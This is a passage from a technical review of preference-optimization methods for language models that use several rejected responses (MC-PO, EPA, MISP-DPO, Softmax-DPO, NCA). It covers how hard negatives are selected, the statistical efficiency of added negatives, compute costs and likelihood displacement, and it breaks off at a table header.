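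Chen and colleagues also tried always taking the candidate with the highest weight, and always taking the one with the lowest. The lowest-weight rule gave poor results that varied a lot between runs, which fits the gradient argument. The highest-weight rule came close to MC-PO when all five candidates were available. Both got worse as the researchers removed the better-ranked candidates, but this also left fewer candidates to choose from, so the test can't show whether the decline came from the candidates' quality or their number.

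The corrupted copies were preferred responses with two tokens swapped at random. Training with these copies as the rejected responses ruined the model. Earlier work cited in the paper had shown that DPO can make the preferred response less likely when the two responses are nearly identical. MC-PO did better than random selection but still scored 6.9 points lower on AlpacaEval and 5.7 lower on Arena-Hard than with clean data. Chen and colleagues' explanation is that MC-PO picks semantically hard negatives and passes over near-copies. It isn't obvious why MC-PO would pass over near-copies, since they share almost all their tokens with the preferred response. A near-copy's log ratio should therefore rise along with the preferred response's, making the near-copy more likely to be selected.

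The gains were smaller when all the candidates came from one model. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and its own samples, MC-PO scored 66.90% on AlpacaEval and DPO scored 64.22%. On Arena-Hard, MC-PO scored 76.71% and DPO 75.88%, but another method, CPO, did best with 77.92%. Chen and colleagues attribute the smaller gains to the low diversity of the candidates. If they are right, selection rules help least when the candidates are the model's own samples, the source that best matches the theory.

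The online version splits training into three parts and regenerates the responses with the current model before each. It scored 72.63% on AlpacaEval and 77.71% on Arena-Hard. Online DPO, which picks its rejected response at random, scored 73.28% on Arena-Hard and the same 72.63% on AlpacaEval, according to the paper's text. Unless the matching figure is a copying error, selecting the rejected responses made no difference on AlpacaEval, and the whole improvement there over offline training came from regenerating the responses. On Arena-Hard, online DPO did worse than offline DPO.

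### Adding easy negatives

Hong and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. Their method, Energy Preference Alignment (EPA), keeps the rejected responses to the same prompt, which they call strong negatives, and adds responses to other prompts from the same training batch, which they call weak negatives. EPA compares all of them with the preferred response in one softmax. It is equivalent to DPO when it uses one strong negative and no weak ones.

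They started from the observation that, after DPO training, the implied rewards of mismatched answers were not much lower than those of ordinary rejected answers, although any judge would find the mismatched answers far worse. This is probably because DPO's reward measures change relative to the reference policy, which already gives a mismatched answer almost no probability, and nothing in ordinary training specifically lowers it further. Lowering the reward also takes a large change in probability. At β = 0.01, the value in most of their experiments, the log probability of an answer has to fall by 69 before its weight relative to an unchanged answer halves.

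Hong and colleagues trace the problem to the Bradley–Terry model, whose maximum likelihood solution need not be unique, as the example of D shows. They replace it with a model of the probability that a response beats every other possible response:

p(y|x) = exp r(x,y) / Σ exp r(x,y′), with y′ running over all responses.

If people could only ever prefer a finite set of responses, the exact likelihood provably has a unique solution, which equals the true reward plus a constant for each prompt. But this argument compares the new loss, computed over every response, with a pairwise loss computed only over what the data contain. On a finite set of responses, the pairwise loss would also have a unique solution if every pair appeared in the data with realistic disagreement among judges. EPA itself uses a finite sample, so the reward for response D is unconstrained unless D also answers another prompt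 in the dataset.

To justify the sampling, Hong and colleagues adapt theorems on a technique called energy discrepancy. The estimation error vanishes as the numbers of preferred responses and negatives grow, provided the negatives come from a suitable random perturbation of the preferred response. They don't show that EPA's mixture of negatives meets this condition. They chose the mixture by the rule of thumb that some negatives should resemble the preferred response and others should vary widely. In the 2024 abstract, they claimed that EPA's approximation error almost surely vanishes with enough negatives. The published abstract (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) omits this claim.

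The experiments involved training a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. The table shows some of the mixtures tested, with AlpacaEval win rates corrected for answer length.

| Strong negatives | Weak negatives | AlpacaEval 2 (%) | MT-bench (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | | 8.16 | 6.44 |
| 0 | 2 | 9.37 | 6.57 |
| 1 | 0 (DPO) | 17.43 | 7.55 |
| 1 | 1 | 21.14 | 7.29 |
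| 1 | 2 | 19.20 | 7.71 |
| 1 | 6 | 16.63 | 7.57 |
| 3 | 0 (InfoNCA) | 17.30 | 7.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 22.03 | 7.58 |
| 3 | 8 | 24.54 | 7.19 |
| 3 | 10 | 23.58 | 7.43 |

Training on weak negatives alone taught the model almost nothing, as you would expect if they only teach it to match answers to prompts. Adding a few to the strong ones helped on AlpacaEval, but the best number to add depends on the benchmark. Eight weak negatives with three strong ones gave the best AlpacaEval result in the table but the worst MT-bench score of any mixture that included a strong negative. The InfoNCA row may differ from the others in more than its lack of weak negatives, since InfoNCA normally trains towards soft targets.

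The weak negatives seem to work partly by slowing overfitting. DPO's MT-bench score fell quickly after the first pass through the data, while EPA's peaked at the end of the second and then declined more slowly.

Adding a constant to the rejected response's score inside the DPO loss improved AlpacaEval as much as the weak negatives did, with results of 22.33% and 7.67. Hong and colleagues note that a constant of 1.4 has about the same effect as putting four copies of the rejected response in the softmax, since e^1.4 is about 4. EPA with an added constant reached 23.00% and 7.68, so the weak negatives added little to the constant's effect. The weak negatives also require more computation and memory, which Hong and colleagues call a major handicap.

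### Choosing for variety

Hard negatives can still be repetitive if they all contain the same mistake. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Importance Sampling for Multi-Negative Multimodal Direct Preference Optimization*, address this for models that answer questions about images. Their method, MISP-DPO, uses images as the negatives. It keeps the written answer fixed, and the softmax compares the answer's implied reward given the correct image with its implied rewards given three wrong images. Training can lower this loss only by changing the answer's probability by different amounts for different images. The method also uses an ordinary DPO loss on written answers.

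To find the three images, Li and colleagues represent each image and its prompt as a vector with CLIP, a network that places pictures and text in a common space. They subtract each candidate's vector from the correct one and pass the difference through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild its input from a small number of active features. A candidate scores highly if the autoencoder rebuilds this difference badly and the difference activates the features strongly. The algorithm then picks images one at a time, adding a bonus for differing from those already picked. For a picture of a fruit cake, it picked images such as sandwiches and differently decorated cakes.

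They trained three models on about 5,000 examples, using wrong images from the COCO photo collection. The table gives the percentage of MMHal-Bench answers that contain invented details, so lower is better.

| Negative images | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (DPO on text only) | 37.5 | 11.5 | 18.8 |
| Three at random | 36.5 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| Three selected by MISP-DPO | 32.3 | 11.5 | 13.5 |

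Selected images beat random ones on all three models. But on the larger Qwen model, selected images did no better on this measure than using no negative images, and random images did worse. The benchmark has only 96 questions, so the difference between 11.5% and 16.7% is five answers.

Choosing the images most similar to the correct one worked badly on the smaller Qwen model, with a rate of 19.8%. A very similar image may fit the written answer equally well, in which case it isn't a true negative. On the larger model, the rate with this rule was 12.5%, one answer behind MISP-DPO.

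### How selection changes the reward

The consistency results for the softmax loss assume that the negatives come from q. Selecting hard negatives by score violates this assumption because it changes their distribution. If no judge has compared the responses, it also changes the learned reward.

For MC-PO's rule, the size of the change is easy to work out. Suppose the preferred responses are draws from the target p and the candidates are draws from q. With many candidates, the selected negative follows the model's own distribution, q exp r / Z. The pairwise loss still learns the log ratio of the preferred distribution to the negative one, so training settles where

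r = log p − log(q exp r / Z) + constant = log(p/q) − r + constant.

Solving for r gives half of log(p/q), plus a constant. In the three-response example, the values of exp r are in the ratio 1 : 1.4 : 2.4 instead of 1 : 2 : 6. With five candidates, as in the Nectar experiments, the ratio would be about 1 : 1.5 : 2.8. The responses keep their order, but the gaps between their rewards shrink to little more than half their size. For DPO, halving the gaps has the same effect on the final policy as doubling β.

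This happens because MC-PO uses the scores twice. A high-scoring candidate is more likely to be chosen as the rejected response, and the pairwise loss then gives it a larger weight. In the first worked example, the average MC-PO update gives y1 about 14 times as much weight as y2, compared with 4.5 times for the softmax.

The problem remains even if a judge compares all the responses first. If the developer then keeps one losing response per prompt and favours high scores, strong losing responses are kept more often than weak ones. The remaining pairs therefore understate how often strong responses win. McFadden's correction for sampled alternatives covers this case, because the chance of keeping a given pair depends on which response won.

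Chen and colleagues do not describe a correction for this bias. It probably matters less in their Nectar experiments than the calculation implies, because the top-ranked response always counts as preferred. That means there is no true log ratio to distort, and training keeps widening the gap to whichever candidate it selects. The bias would matter more with noisy human choices, or with demonstrations that the model should match.

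Hong and colleagues don't correct for their mixture either. EPA takes fixed numbers of responses from two very different sources and treats them alike, as in the example of the researcher who always samples one flat and one house. Li and colleagues include a correction in their gradient, dividing each image's contribution by its probability of selection. But their algorithm always picks the highest-scoring images, so there are no such probabilities to divide by, and reweighting can't account for images the algorithm never selects.

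Plain contrastive divergence already offers a remedy for MC-PO. If y0 can also be drawn, as in the printed algorithm, the probability of drawing each response equals its weight in the softmax over all L+1 responses. The plain update raises the score of y0 and lowers the score of the drawn response, both with a weight of one. Averaged over draws, this update equals the gradient of the softmax loss with all L candidates, so the target stays the same. It requires gradients for only two responses per prompt but is noisier than the full softmax.

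## How many rejected responses are worth their cost

In the full softmax, each extra rejected response makes the estimate more precise, but the training step requires more compute. How fast the precision grows depends mostly on how far the target distribution is from the baseline q.

### When the target is close to the baseline

Suppose the reward is r(x,y) = θ f(y), where f(y) is a single feature of the response, such as whether it cites a source. The developer wants to estimate θ, whose true value is near zero, so the target is almost identical to q. Let σ² be the variance of f under q.

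Exact maximum likelihood compares f(y0) with the average of f over all of q, which it knows, so the difference has variance σ². The softmax loss has to estimate that average from N rejected responses. This adds σ²/N to the variance, for a total of σ²(1 + 1/N). Information is the inverse of variance, so the softmax extracts

1 / (1 + 1/N) = N/(N+1)

of the information that exact maximum likelihood would get from the same preferred response. This statistical efficiency is 50% with one rejected response, 75% with three and 87.5% with seven.

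The curvature of the loss gives the same result for any number of parameters. The curvature of log Z(x) is the variance of the reward's gradient under the model's distribution, which here is nearly q. The curvature of the softmax loss is the variance of that gradient within the set of N+1 responses. Random draws vary less around their own mean than around the true mean, so the variance within the set is on average N/(N+1) times the variance under the full distribution.

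So if the target is close to q, using three rejected responses instead of one is worth as much as collecting 50% more pairs, and no number of rejected responses is worth more than doubling the number of pairs. The same figures apply when a judge picks the best of N+1 responses of nearly equal quality.

Epidemiologists know this result from matched case-control studies, which compare each person who has a disease (a case) with several similar people who don't (controls). The usual likelihood for these studies is a softmax over the case and its controls, where the case corresponds to the preferred response. Katki, Berndt and colleagues (2023), in *Increase in power by obtaining 10 or more controls per case*, use the classical formula 2J/(J+1) for the efficiency of J controls per case relative to one. This ratio approaches 2 as J grows, so J controls provide J/(J+1) of the information available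 from an unlimited number.

A rule of thumb in epidemiology is to stop at four controls per case, which provide 80% of the efficiency of an unlimited number. *Application of the matched nested case-control design to the secondary analysis* reports that a fifth raises efficiency by only 4%, which matches the formula, since 5/6 is 4% more than 4/5. But Katki and colleagues show that small gains in information can matter when the standard of proof is high. In a genetic study with a very strict significance threshold, where one control per case gives a 20% chance of detecting an effect, four controls raise that chance to 65%, ten to 78% and fifty to 84%.

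A different estimator might estimate the reward more precisely from the same sampled responses. *Efficiency of the maximum partial likelihood estimator for nested case control sampling* (2009) shows that the equivalent method in survival analysis can generally be improved on, but that it approaches the best achievable precision when the data fall into many separate strata. Prompts are rather like strata, because we can learn little from the responses to one prompt about which responses are likely for another. Replacing the softmax with a more elaborate estimator would therefore probably improve precision only slightly.

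### The square-root rule

Let c be the cost of a preferred response together with its label, and k the cost of each rejected response. An example with N rejected responses then costs c + kN, and its information per unit of cost is proportional to

N / [(N+1)(c + kN)].

Setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives kN² = c, so the best number is

N = √(c/k).

The table shows information per unit of cost as a percentage of its highest value for each cost ratio.

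| N | Efficiency (%) | Value for money, c/k = 1 (%) | Value for money, c/k = 16 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 74 |
| 2 | 67 | 89 | 93 |
| 4 | 80 | 64 | 100 |
| 8 | 89 | 40 | 93 |
| 16 | 94 | 22 | 74 |

If preferred and rejected responses cost the same, pairing each preferred response with one rejected response is best, and a developer with money left over should buy more pairs. This is a good argument for the standard practice of using pairs when labels are cheap. If a preferred response costs 16 times as much as a rejected one, four rejected responses per preferred one is best. Using half or twice as many loses only 7%, so a rough estimate of the cost ratio is good enough.

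The rule also appears in the design of two-group experiments, and preferred and rejected responses are two such groups. *Exact Power and Sample Size Calculations for the Two One-Sided Tests* credits Pentico with showing that, for a fixed budget, the two sample sizes should be inversely proportional to the square roots of their unit costs.

The rule applies only if the developer can buy more preferred responses. A developer with a fixed set of them has already spent c and only has to decide whether the next rejected response is worth k. Going from N to N+1 rejected responses raises efficiency by 1/[(N+1)(N+2)], which is 17 percentage points for the second, 5 for the fourth and 1.4 for the eighth.

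### When good responses are rare

These figures are too optimistic when the target is far from q. Suppose good responses make up 1% of q and 50% of the target, and all good responses have one reward and all others have another. Then exp r is proportional to 0.5/0.01 = 50 for good responses and 0.5/0.99 = 0.505 for the rest, so the model has to learn a ratio of 99 to 1.

With exact maximum likelihood, each preferred response is good or not with equal probability, so the information is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With one rejected response, about half of the pairs contain one good response and one ordinary one, and the others carry no information about the ratio. In an informative pair, the good response is the preferred one with probability 0.99. Because that outcome is almost certain in advance, observing it gives only 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. Averaged over all pairs, the information is about 0.005, which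 is 2% of the 0.25 from exact maximum likelihood.

With ten rejected responses, a typical informative set contains one good response and ten ordinary ones. The good one is preferred with probability 99/(99 + 10), or 0.91. This outcome is less predictable than that of an informative pair, so the set contains about eight times as much information. Adding up all the possible sets gives an efficiency of 17%.

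| N | Efficiency when the target is close to q (%) | Efficiency when good responses are rare (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 2 |
| 3 | 75 | 6 |
| 10 | 91 | 17 |
| 30 | 97 | 41 |
| 100 | 99 | 74 |

Extra rejected responses are worth far more here than in the first case, so the low percentages are no reason for the developer to give up on sampling. Going from one rejected response to ten is worth almost nine times as many pairs, whereas the limit in the first case was twice as many. The most economical number also rises, from 1 to 8 when c/k = 1 and from 4 to around 30 when c/k = 16. The square-root rule therefore gives too small a number when the target is far from q.

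Epidemiologists recognise the same exceptions. Katki and colleagues write that more than four controls help when exposures are rare or odds ratios are large. In the example, the "exposure" is being a good response, which is true of 1% of the "controls", and the odds ratio is 99.

### The exponential of the KL divergence

The example is a small case of a general result. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that importance sampling needs roughly exp(KL) samples, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the target from the sampling distribution.

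Their theorem bears directly on the normalising constant. Let Ẑ be the average of exp r over n samples from q, this time without the preferred response. Let ρ(y) = p(y|x)/q(y|x), and let Y be a draw from the target. If n = exp(KL + t) for some t ≥ 0, then

E|Ẑ/Z − 1| ≤ e^(−t/4) + 2 √P(log ρ(Y) > KL + t/2).

In the other direction, if n = exp(KL − t), the probability that Ẑ reaches even a fraction 1 − δ of the true Z is at most

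e^(−t/2) + P(log ρ(Y) ≤ KL − t/2) / (1 − δ).

With too few samples, the estimate is usually too low. In the rare-response example, ten samples from q contain no good response 90% of the time, and Ẑ is then about half of Z. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that the sample size is necessary by using the constant function 1, which is the hardest function to average. Averaging it by importance sampling amounts to estimating the normalising constant. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (Sanz-Alonso, 2016) uses a different method to derive necessary sample sizes for KL and several other measures of distance.

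In the example, KL is 1.6 and exp(KL) is only 5, but the table shows that five rejected responses are far too few for high efficiency. The threshold is blurred because log ρ(Y) has a standard deviation of 2.3 under the target, a factor of 10 either way, so the transition runs from less than one sample to about 50. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) similarly points out that the full theorem is more precise than the exp(KL) threshold readers tend to take from its abstract. The bounds are also loose. Bringing the first term of the upper bound down to 0.1 takes 10,000 times exp(KL) samples, and Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to find the best error bounds.

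The threshold is most useful for showing how quickly the required number of samples grows with response length. One of their examples compares two binomial distributions, and it can be adapted to responses. Suppose a response involves 20 independent yes-or-no choices, each made well 50% of the time under q and 90% of the time under the target. Then exp(KL) is about 1,600, and with 40 choices it rises to about 2.5 million.

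A calculation based on the variance of the weights gives an even larger figure, about 20,000 samples for the 20 choices. Chatterjee and Diaconis consider such figures unnecessarily large. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the difference to a few very large weights, which dominate the variance but have less influence on KL because KL averages the logarithms of the weights. The variance-based sample size is never smaller than exp(KL) and can be larger by any factor.

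Training doesn't need nearly this many rejected responses per prompt, because the softmax loss is consistent at every N and a network pools what it learns across thousands of prompts. The threshold is roughly where the softmax starts to behave like exact maximum likelihood on each prompt. Below it, the developer needs more preferred responses to make up for the missing rejected ones.

With ordinary preference judgements, the target is probably fairly close to q. If judges follow Luce's rule and the true rewards are normally distributed, the 73% agreement among researchers in the summarisation project implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 and a KL of about 1.5, so exp(KL) is 4 or 5. The KL between demonstrations and a model's samples could easily be in the tens, because people and models write differently in many small ways.

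### The ceiling of log(N+1)

The InfoNCE lower bound on mutual information has the same limit. With N rejected responses, the bound is log(N+1) minus the average loss, and because the loss can't be negative, the bound can't exceed log(N+1). That maximum is 0.69 nats for one rejected response, 2.4 for ten and 4.6 for a hundred. A bound of 10 nats would require about 22,000 rejected responses.

This ceiling is closely related to the exp(KL) threshold. If the rejected responses are answers to other prompts, q is the distribution of answers averaged over prompts, and the mutual information is the average KL divergence of the target from q. The bound can reach the mutual information only if N+1 is at least the exponential of this average KL divergence.

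Lv, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning*, report the ceiling from Sordoni and others, but state it for a related estimator called MINE. They worry that the gradients of such estimators become unstable with few negatives, and propose a different loss for that case. In a synthetic test with one negative, their preferred estimator wasn't consistently more accurate than MINE, but its gradients varied much less. Instability seems less serious for the softmax loss, because the denominator includes the preferred response and no score can get a weight above one.

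A low ceiling also doesn't prevent learning. The best score function is the same for any number of negatives, so a model can learn a log ratio of 10 from pairs, though slowly, because most pairs become trivially easy long before the ratio is right. The ceiling matters to someone who uses the loss itself as a measurement.

### Hundreds of negatives in word prediction

Ma and Collins proved that the precision of ranking NCE approaches that of maximum likelihood as the number of negatives, K, grows. Their Theorem 4.6 compares the two methods' mean squared parameter error, multiplied by the number of training examples, in the limit of many examples. Once K passes some threshold K0, these scaled errors differ by at most C/√K, for some constant C.

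This is an upper bound, and the true gap can shrink faster. When the target is close to q, the error of the softmax is (N+1)/N times that of maximum likelihood, so the gap shrinks like 1/N. For the binary form, Ma and Collins prove a bound of C/K under that form's stronger assumptions. The theorem also requires bounded scores, and it doesn't rule out an enormous C when the scores are large. It guarantees that more negatives eventually help, but a developer can't use it to choose how many to sample.

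Their simulations are more informative about small values of K. They generated data with 200 contexts, 100 possible labels and four features, then measured the KL divergence between the estimated and true distributions for various combinations of K and dataset size. Ranking NCE became comparable to maximum likelihood as K grew. With a large dataset, a very small K seemed to be enough. The theory suggests this is because the ratio of the two errors doesn't depend on dataset size, but both errors shrink as the dataset grows, so the difference between them eventually becomes too small to matter.

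The table gives the perplexity of ranking NCE for three sizes of network trained on the Penn Treebank news text, with 200 to 1,600 negatives per word. Lower perplexity is better.

| Negatives per word | Small network | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 113.8 | 83.2 | 79.3 |
| 400 | 112.9 | 82.3 | 77.9 |
| 800 | 111.9 | 81.4 | 77.8 |
| 1,600 | 110.6 | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| Exact maximum likelihood | 111.5 | 82.7 | 78.4 |

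Eight times as many negatives reduced perplexity by only 2 or 3%. With 1,600 negatives, ranking NCE did slightly better than exact maximum likelihood on all three networks. Efficiency can't explain this, since ranking NCE approaches maximum likelihood as the number of negatives grows. The sampling may have reduced overfitting, since a penalty that kept the normalising constants close to one improved maximum likelihood even more, to perplexities of 105.4, 79.9 and 77.0.

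A word-prediction network processes the context once, and each extra negative word then takes little more computation than one product of two vectors. If k is a ten-thousandth of c, the square-root rule gives N = 100. But a whole response needs its own pass through a network with billions of parameters, so the experiments of 2018 provide little evidence about how many responses a language model should use.

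### Experiments with two to sixteen responses

Chen and colleagues tested MC-PO with different numbers of rejected responses, which it draws from a pool of candidates in proportion to exp r. The table compares this selection with random draws for Llama-3.1-8B-SFT. It gives percentage win rates against GPT-4, with standard deviations over three runs.

| Rejected responses | Random, AlpacaEval 2 | MC-PO, AlpacaEval 2 | Random, Arena-Hard | MC-PO, Arena-Hard |
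|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.74 ± 2.51 | 35.84 ± 0.31 | 60.25 ± 2.12 | 63.77 ± 0.81 |
| 2 | 33.73 ± 0.49 | 36.73 ± 0.59 | 61.53 ± 0.29 | 64.53 ± 0.60 |
| 3 | 34.36 ± 0.56 | 37.40 ± 0.13 | 61.16 ± 0.69 | 66.16 ± 0.13 |

Adding random negatives made almost no difference. If the target is close to q, going from one negative to three should help as much as 50% more prompts, but 50% more prompts might not have improved this model much either. Adding hard negatives did help, by 1.6 points on AlpacaEval and 2.4 on Arena-Hard.

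A single hard negative beat three random ones on both tests. It also took less compute to train on, because MC-PO scores most of its candidates without back-propagating through them. This suggests that a developer should try choosing better rejected responses before adding more of them, although selecting by score also changes the learned reward when the labels are noisy.

In a parallel from epidemiology, *Selecting Controls for Assessing Interaction in Nested Case-control Studies* compares how well different designs detect an interaction between two risk factors. One matched control per case gave about 40% of the information in the full data, and three gave 68%, both a little below J/(J+1). Counter-matching, which picks controls whose exposure differs from the case's, gave 85% with three controls, where ordinary matching would have needed about eight. The formula J/(J+1) describes random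 draws, and choosing controls deliberately can give more information than it predicts. Unlike MC-PO, the usual analysis of counter-matched data corrects for the unequal chances of selection.

Adding random negatives seems to be more useful in recommendation. *On Softmax Direct Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) trains a language model to name the item a user would choose next. The prompt lists the user's history and a set of candidate items, the preferred response is the title of the item the user chose, and the rejected responses are titles of other candidates, drawn at random. The paper's method, Softmax-DPO, puts DPO's implied rewards into a single softmax.

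On LastFM, a music dataset, accuracy kept improving as the number of rejected titles rose from 1 to 3, 5, 8, 10 and 15. Testing stopped at 15 because time and computing resources ran out. Another experiment compared three rejected titles in one softmax with the same number split into pairs. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the model named the right item.

| Training | LastFM | MovieLens | Goodreads |
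|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, one rejected title | 63.4 | 49.5 | 63.8 |
| DPO, three pairs | 64.1 | 49.5 | 66.3 |
| Softmax-DPO, three rejected titles | 64.8 | 52.6 | 66.6 |

Training with three rejected titles in a softmax loss scored 1.4 to 3.2 points higher than training with one. Pairing each of the three separately with the preferred title gave nearly all of this gain on Goodreads but none of it on MovieLens. Chen and colleagues also point out that the validation loss fell faster and further with Softmax-DPO. This is weak evidence because the two losses are on different scales. When all titles have equal scores, the loss starts at 1.39 with three rejected titles and 0.69 with one, so the loss with three has further to fall.

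A large N suits recommendation better than chat for two reasons. The user picks one item from a list, so the target is concentrated on a few titles while the random negatives are spread over all of them, which puts the two distributions far apart. Titles are also only a few words long, so each rejected response takes little compute. The steady improvement up to 15 is therefore expected from the theory for this task, and it doesn't show that a chat model needs 15 rejected answers per prompt.

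For chat, most of InfoNCA's gain on MT-bench came from adding a third response, and adding a fourth helped little. That looks like diminishing returns, but MT-bench is too small to establish how the gain varies with the number of responses.

### Group size in reasoning problems

On problems with checkable answers, the search for a correct response partly determines the number of rejected ones. For ReNCE, Zhang and Stratos sampled eight solutions per problem and kept only problems on which at least half fell short of the highest reward, so each softmax contained four to seven rejected solutions. If the formula for nearby distributions applies, the efficiency is 80 to 88%, so a larger group would add little precision.

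On hard problems, a larger group is also more likely to include a correct solution. If the model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one correct solution is 34% with eight attempts, 56% with 16, and 81% with 32. Getting a correct solution takes 20 attempts on average, and the 19 failures are then already generated, so using them as rejected responses adds only the compute for training.

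When a group is small, the preferred responses can also all be wrong. In ReNCE, a correct answer in the required format earned a reward of 1, a wrong answer in that format earned 0.1, and anything else earned 0. If a group contained no correct solution, wrong answers in the required format could be preferred, and the update then reinforced only the format.

Zhang and Stratos trained a 4-billion-parameter model on eight A100 processors for six days. In each of 50 rounds, ReNCE trained on 4,096 solutions to 512 problems. It also generated solutions to problems that it then discarded. To reduce the number of solutions it had to generate, ReNCE permanently removed any problem on which more than 80% of the solutions had the top reward. That rule may save more generation than a small change in group size would.

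### What each response costs to compute

The compute for one response is easy to estimate in forward passes, where one pass runs the network once over the response. Generating the response takes about one pass, though this is slower in practice than the others because the model produces tokens one after another, while it can score a finished text all at once. DPO needs another pass to score the response under the reference policy. Training on the response takes about three, one forward and roughly two for the backward pass that computes the gradient. In total, DPO takes about five passes for a new sample and four for a response that already exists.

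A developer who trains for several passes can store the responses and their reference scores, and so has to generate and score each response only once. If the developer instead draws fresh samples from the current policy for every pass, both steps have to be repeated each time. If a judge has to read each response, the amount of judging also grows with k, and human judging is likely to cost more than everything else.

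According to Chen and colleagues, the compute Softmax-DPO needs is proportional to K+1 responses for K negatives, compared with 2K for DPO on separate pairs. With 15 negatives, that is 16 responses instead of 30, but DPO makes the same saving if it processes all the pairs from a prompt together.

Processing the prompt often takes most of the computation. In a summarisation task with a 1,000-token prompt and 100-token summaries, eight separate sequences, each including the prompt, contain 8,800 tokens. If the network processes the prompt once and reuses the result for all eight summaries, it handles only 1,800. The developer can do this by placing the summaries one after another behind a single copy of the prompt, using a mask to stop them from attending to each other, and starting each summary's position count from the end of the prompt. The scores are the same as with separate sequences,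 apart from rounding.

Sharing the prompt also changes the best N. Without sharing, a rejected summary takes as much computation as a preferred one, so c/k = 1 and pairs are best. With sharing, the first summary requires processing 1,100 tokens and each further one 100, so c/k = 11 and the square-root rule gives an N of about 3, even if labels are free. Sharing saves much less on reasoning problems. With a 200-token prompt and 5,000-token solutions, it reduces the total tokens processed for eight solutions by only 3%.

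Memory can limit the number of rejected responses more tightly than computation does. Computing a gradient requires storing intermediate results for every token until the backward pass. Because the softmax depends on all N+1 scores, a simple implementation stores these results for all N+1 responses at once, so eight responses need about four times as much of this memory as a pair.

The form of the gradient offers a way around this. The update needs only the gradient of each score, multiplied by a weight: p_0 − 1 for the preferred response and p_i for each rejected one. A program can therefore work in two passes:

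1. Score all N+1 responses without keeping any intermediate results, and compute the softmax weights.
2. Take the responses one at a time. Score each again, this time keeping the intermediate results, back-propagate its score multiplied by its fixed weight, and add the result to a running total.
3. Update the parameters once, with the total.

The result is the exact gradient of the softmax loss if the network gives the same scores both times. Random components such as dropout, which switches off parts of the network during training, must therefore be disabled or repeated identically. The method needs only enough memory for one response, whatever the value of N. It adds one forward pass per response, which raises the training compute from the equivalent of three forward passes to four.

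It works with prompt sharing, but the program then has to sum the gradients reaching the prompt from all the responses and back-propagate through the prompt once at the end.

The first pass also shows which responses barely affect the update. In the worked example, with rewards of 1, 0.5, −1 and −3, the last response has a weight of 0.01. Skipping it in the second pass saves a quarter of the back-propagation and removes about 2% of the downward push. To avoid even this small bias, a developer can instead keep each such response with a probability of, say, one in ten, and multiply its weight by ten when it is kept.

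## What the loss leaves undetermined and where its assumptions fail

With more rejected responses, the softmax loss behaves more like exact maximum likelihood. But even exact maximum likelihood leaves part of the reward undetermined, and it gives wrong rewards when judges don't choose by Luce's rule.

### Scores without a common zero

Because the loss leaves a constant free for each prompt, scores for different prompts aren't comparable. If a reward model gives an answer about tax a 4 and an answer about bread a 1, the tax answer isn't necessarily better. The model would fit the training data just as well if every score for the tax question were 6 points lower. The overall level of each prompt's scores depends on the model's initial weights and on how it generalises between prompts.

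This doesn't affect the optimal policy, but it matters to a developer who discards all training examples below a certain score or who looks for the prompts on which a model does worst.

One remedy is to subtract the average score of several reference responses to the same prompt. A penalty on large rewards has a similar effect. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) studies the pairwise loss with a penalty proportional to the sum of squared rewards, and its equations imply that the rewards of the compared responses sum to zero. Each score then shows how far a response is above or below the average for its prompt, but not whether that average is good. To learn whether it is, a developer needs absolute ratings or judges who compare answers to different prompts.

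### When the preferred response becomes less likely

In DPO the score is β log(π/π_ref), so lowering the scores of all the responses in the data for a prompt moves probability to other responses. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and the rejected response a probability of 10% each, and training lowers the first to 5% and the second to 0.5%. With β = 0.1, the loss improves from 0.69 to 0.58, although the preferred response is now half as likely. The 14.5 percentage points they lost have gone to responses that no judge has compared with either of them. Adding more rejected responses doesn't prevent this, because the softmax also depends only on ratios.

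*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls this likelihood displacement. The paper calls it benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, for example because they mean the same thing, and catastrophic if they are much worse or even opposite in meaning. Catastrophic displacement can happen with a single prompt and one-token responses. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that DPO also lowered the likelihoods of both preferred and rejected responses on test data.

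Chen and colleagues suggest that the preferred response's score falls mainly because the loss focuses on relative scores. That explains why the loss doesn't prevent the fall, but not what starts it, since DPO pushes the preferred score up exactly as hard as it pushes the rejected one down. The fall probably starts because both scores depend on the same model parameters, so when the responses have many tokens in common, lowering one score tends to lower the other.

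### Scoring each response on its own

NCA, the companion method to InfoNCA, fixes the reward's level by using the binary form of noise-contrastive estimation, which classifies each response separately. With equal numbers of responses from the target distribution p and the reference policy q, the probability that a given response came from the target is σ(log(p/q)). NCA models this probability as σ(r), so the ideal reward is exactly log(p/q), with no free constant. A reward of zero means that the response is equally likely under p and q.

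For one preferred response and N rejected ones, the loss is

−log σ(r(x,y0)) − [1/(N+1)] Σ log σ(−r(x,yi)), with i running from 0 to N.

The first term raises the preferred score, while the second lowers every score, including the preferred one. Their effects on the preferred score cancel at r = log(N+1), which is log 2 for a pair. With a pair and β = 0.1, the preferred response would have to be 1,024 times as likely as under the reference policy to reach that point, so in practice the loss nearly always raises its score.

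At the start of training, NCA and DPO push a pair's scores in the same directions. They differ once both scores have fallen. If the preferred response is at −2 and the rejected one at −4, DPO pushes the first up and the second down, each with a weight of only 0.12, because the gap is already wide. NCA pushes the preferred response up with a weight of 0.82 and the rejected one down with a weight of 0.01. In experiments comparing the two, the likelihood of preferred responses rose with NCA and fell with DPO.

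Chen and colleagues then compared the two methods on mathematics and coding, using UltraInteract, a set of paired solutions to reasoning problems. The table gives percentage scores for two models.

| Benchmark | 7B before | 7B, DPO | 7B, NCA | 8×7B before | 8×7B, DPO | 8×7B, NCA |
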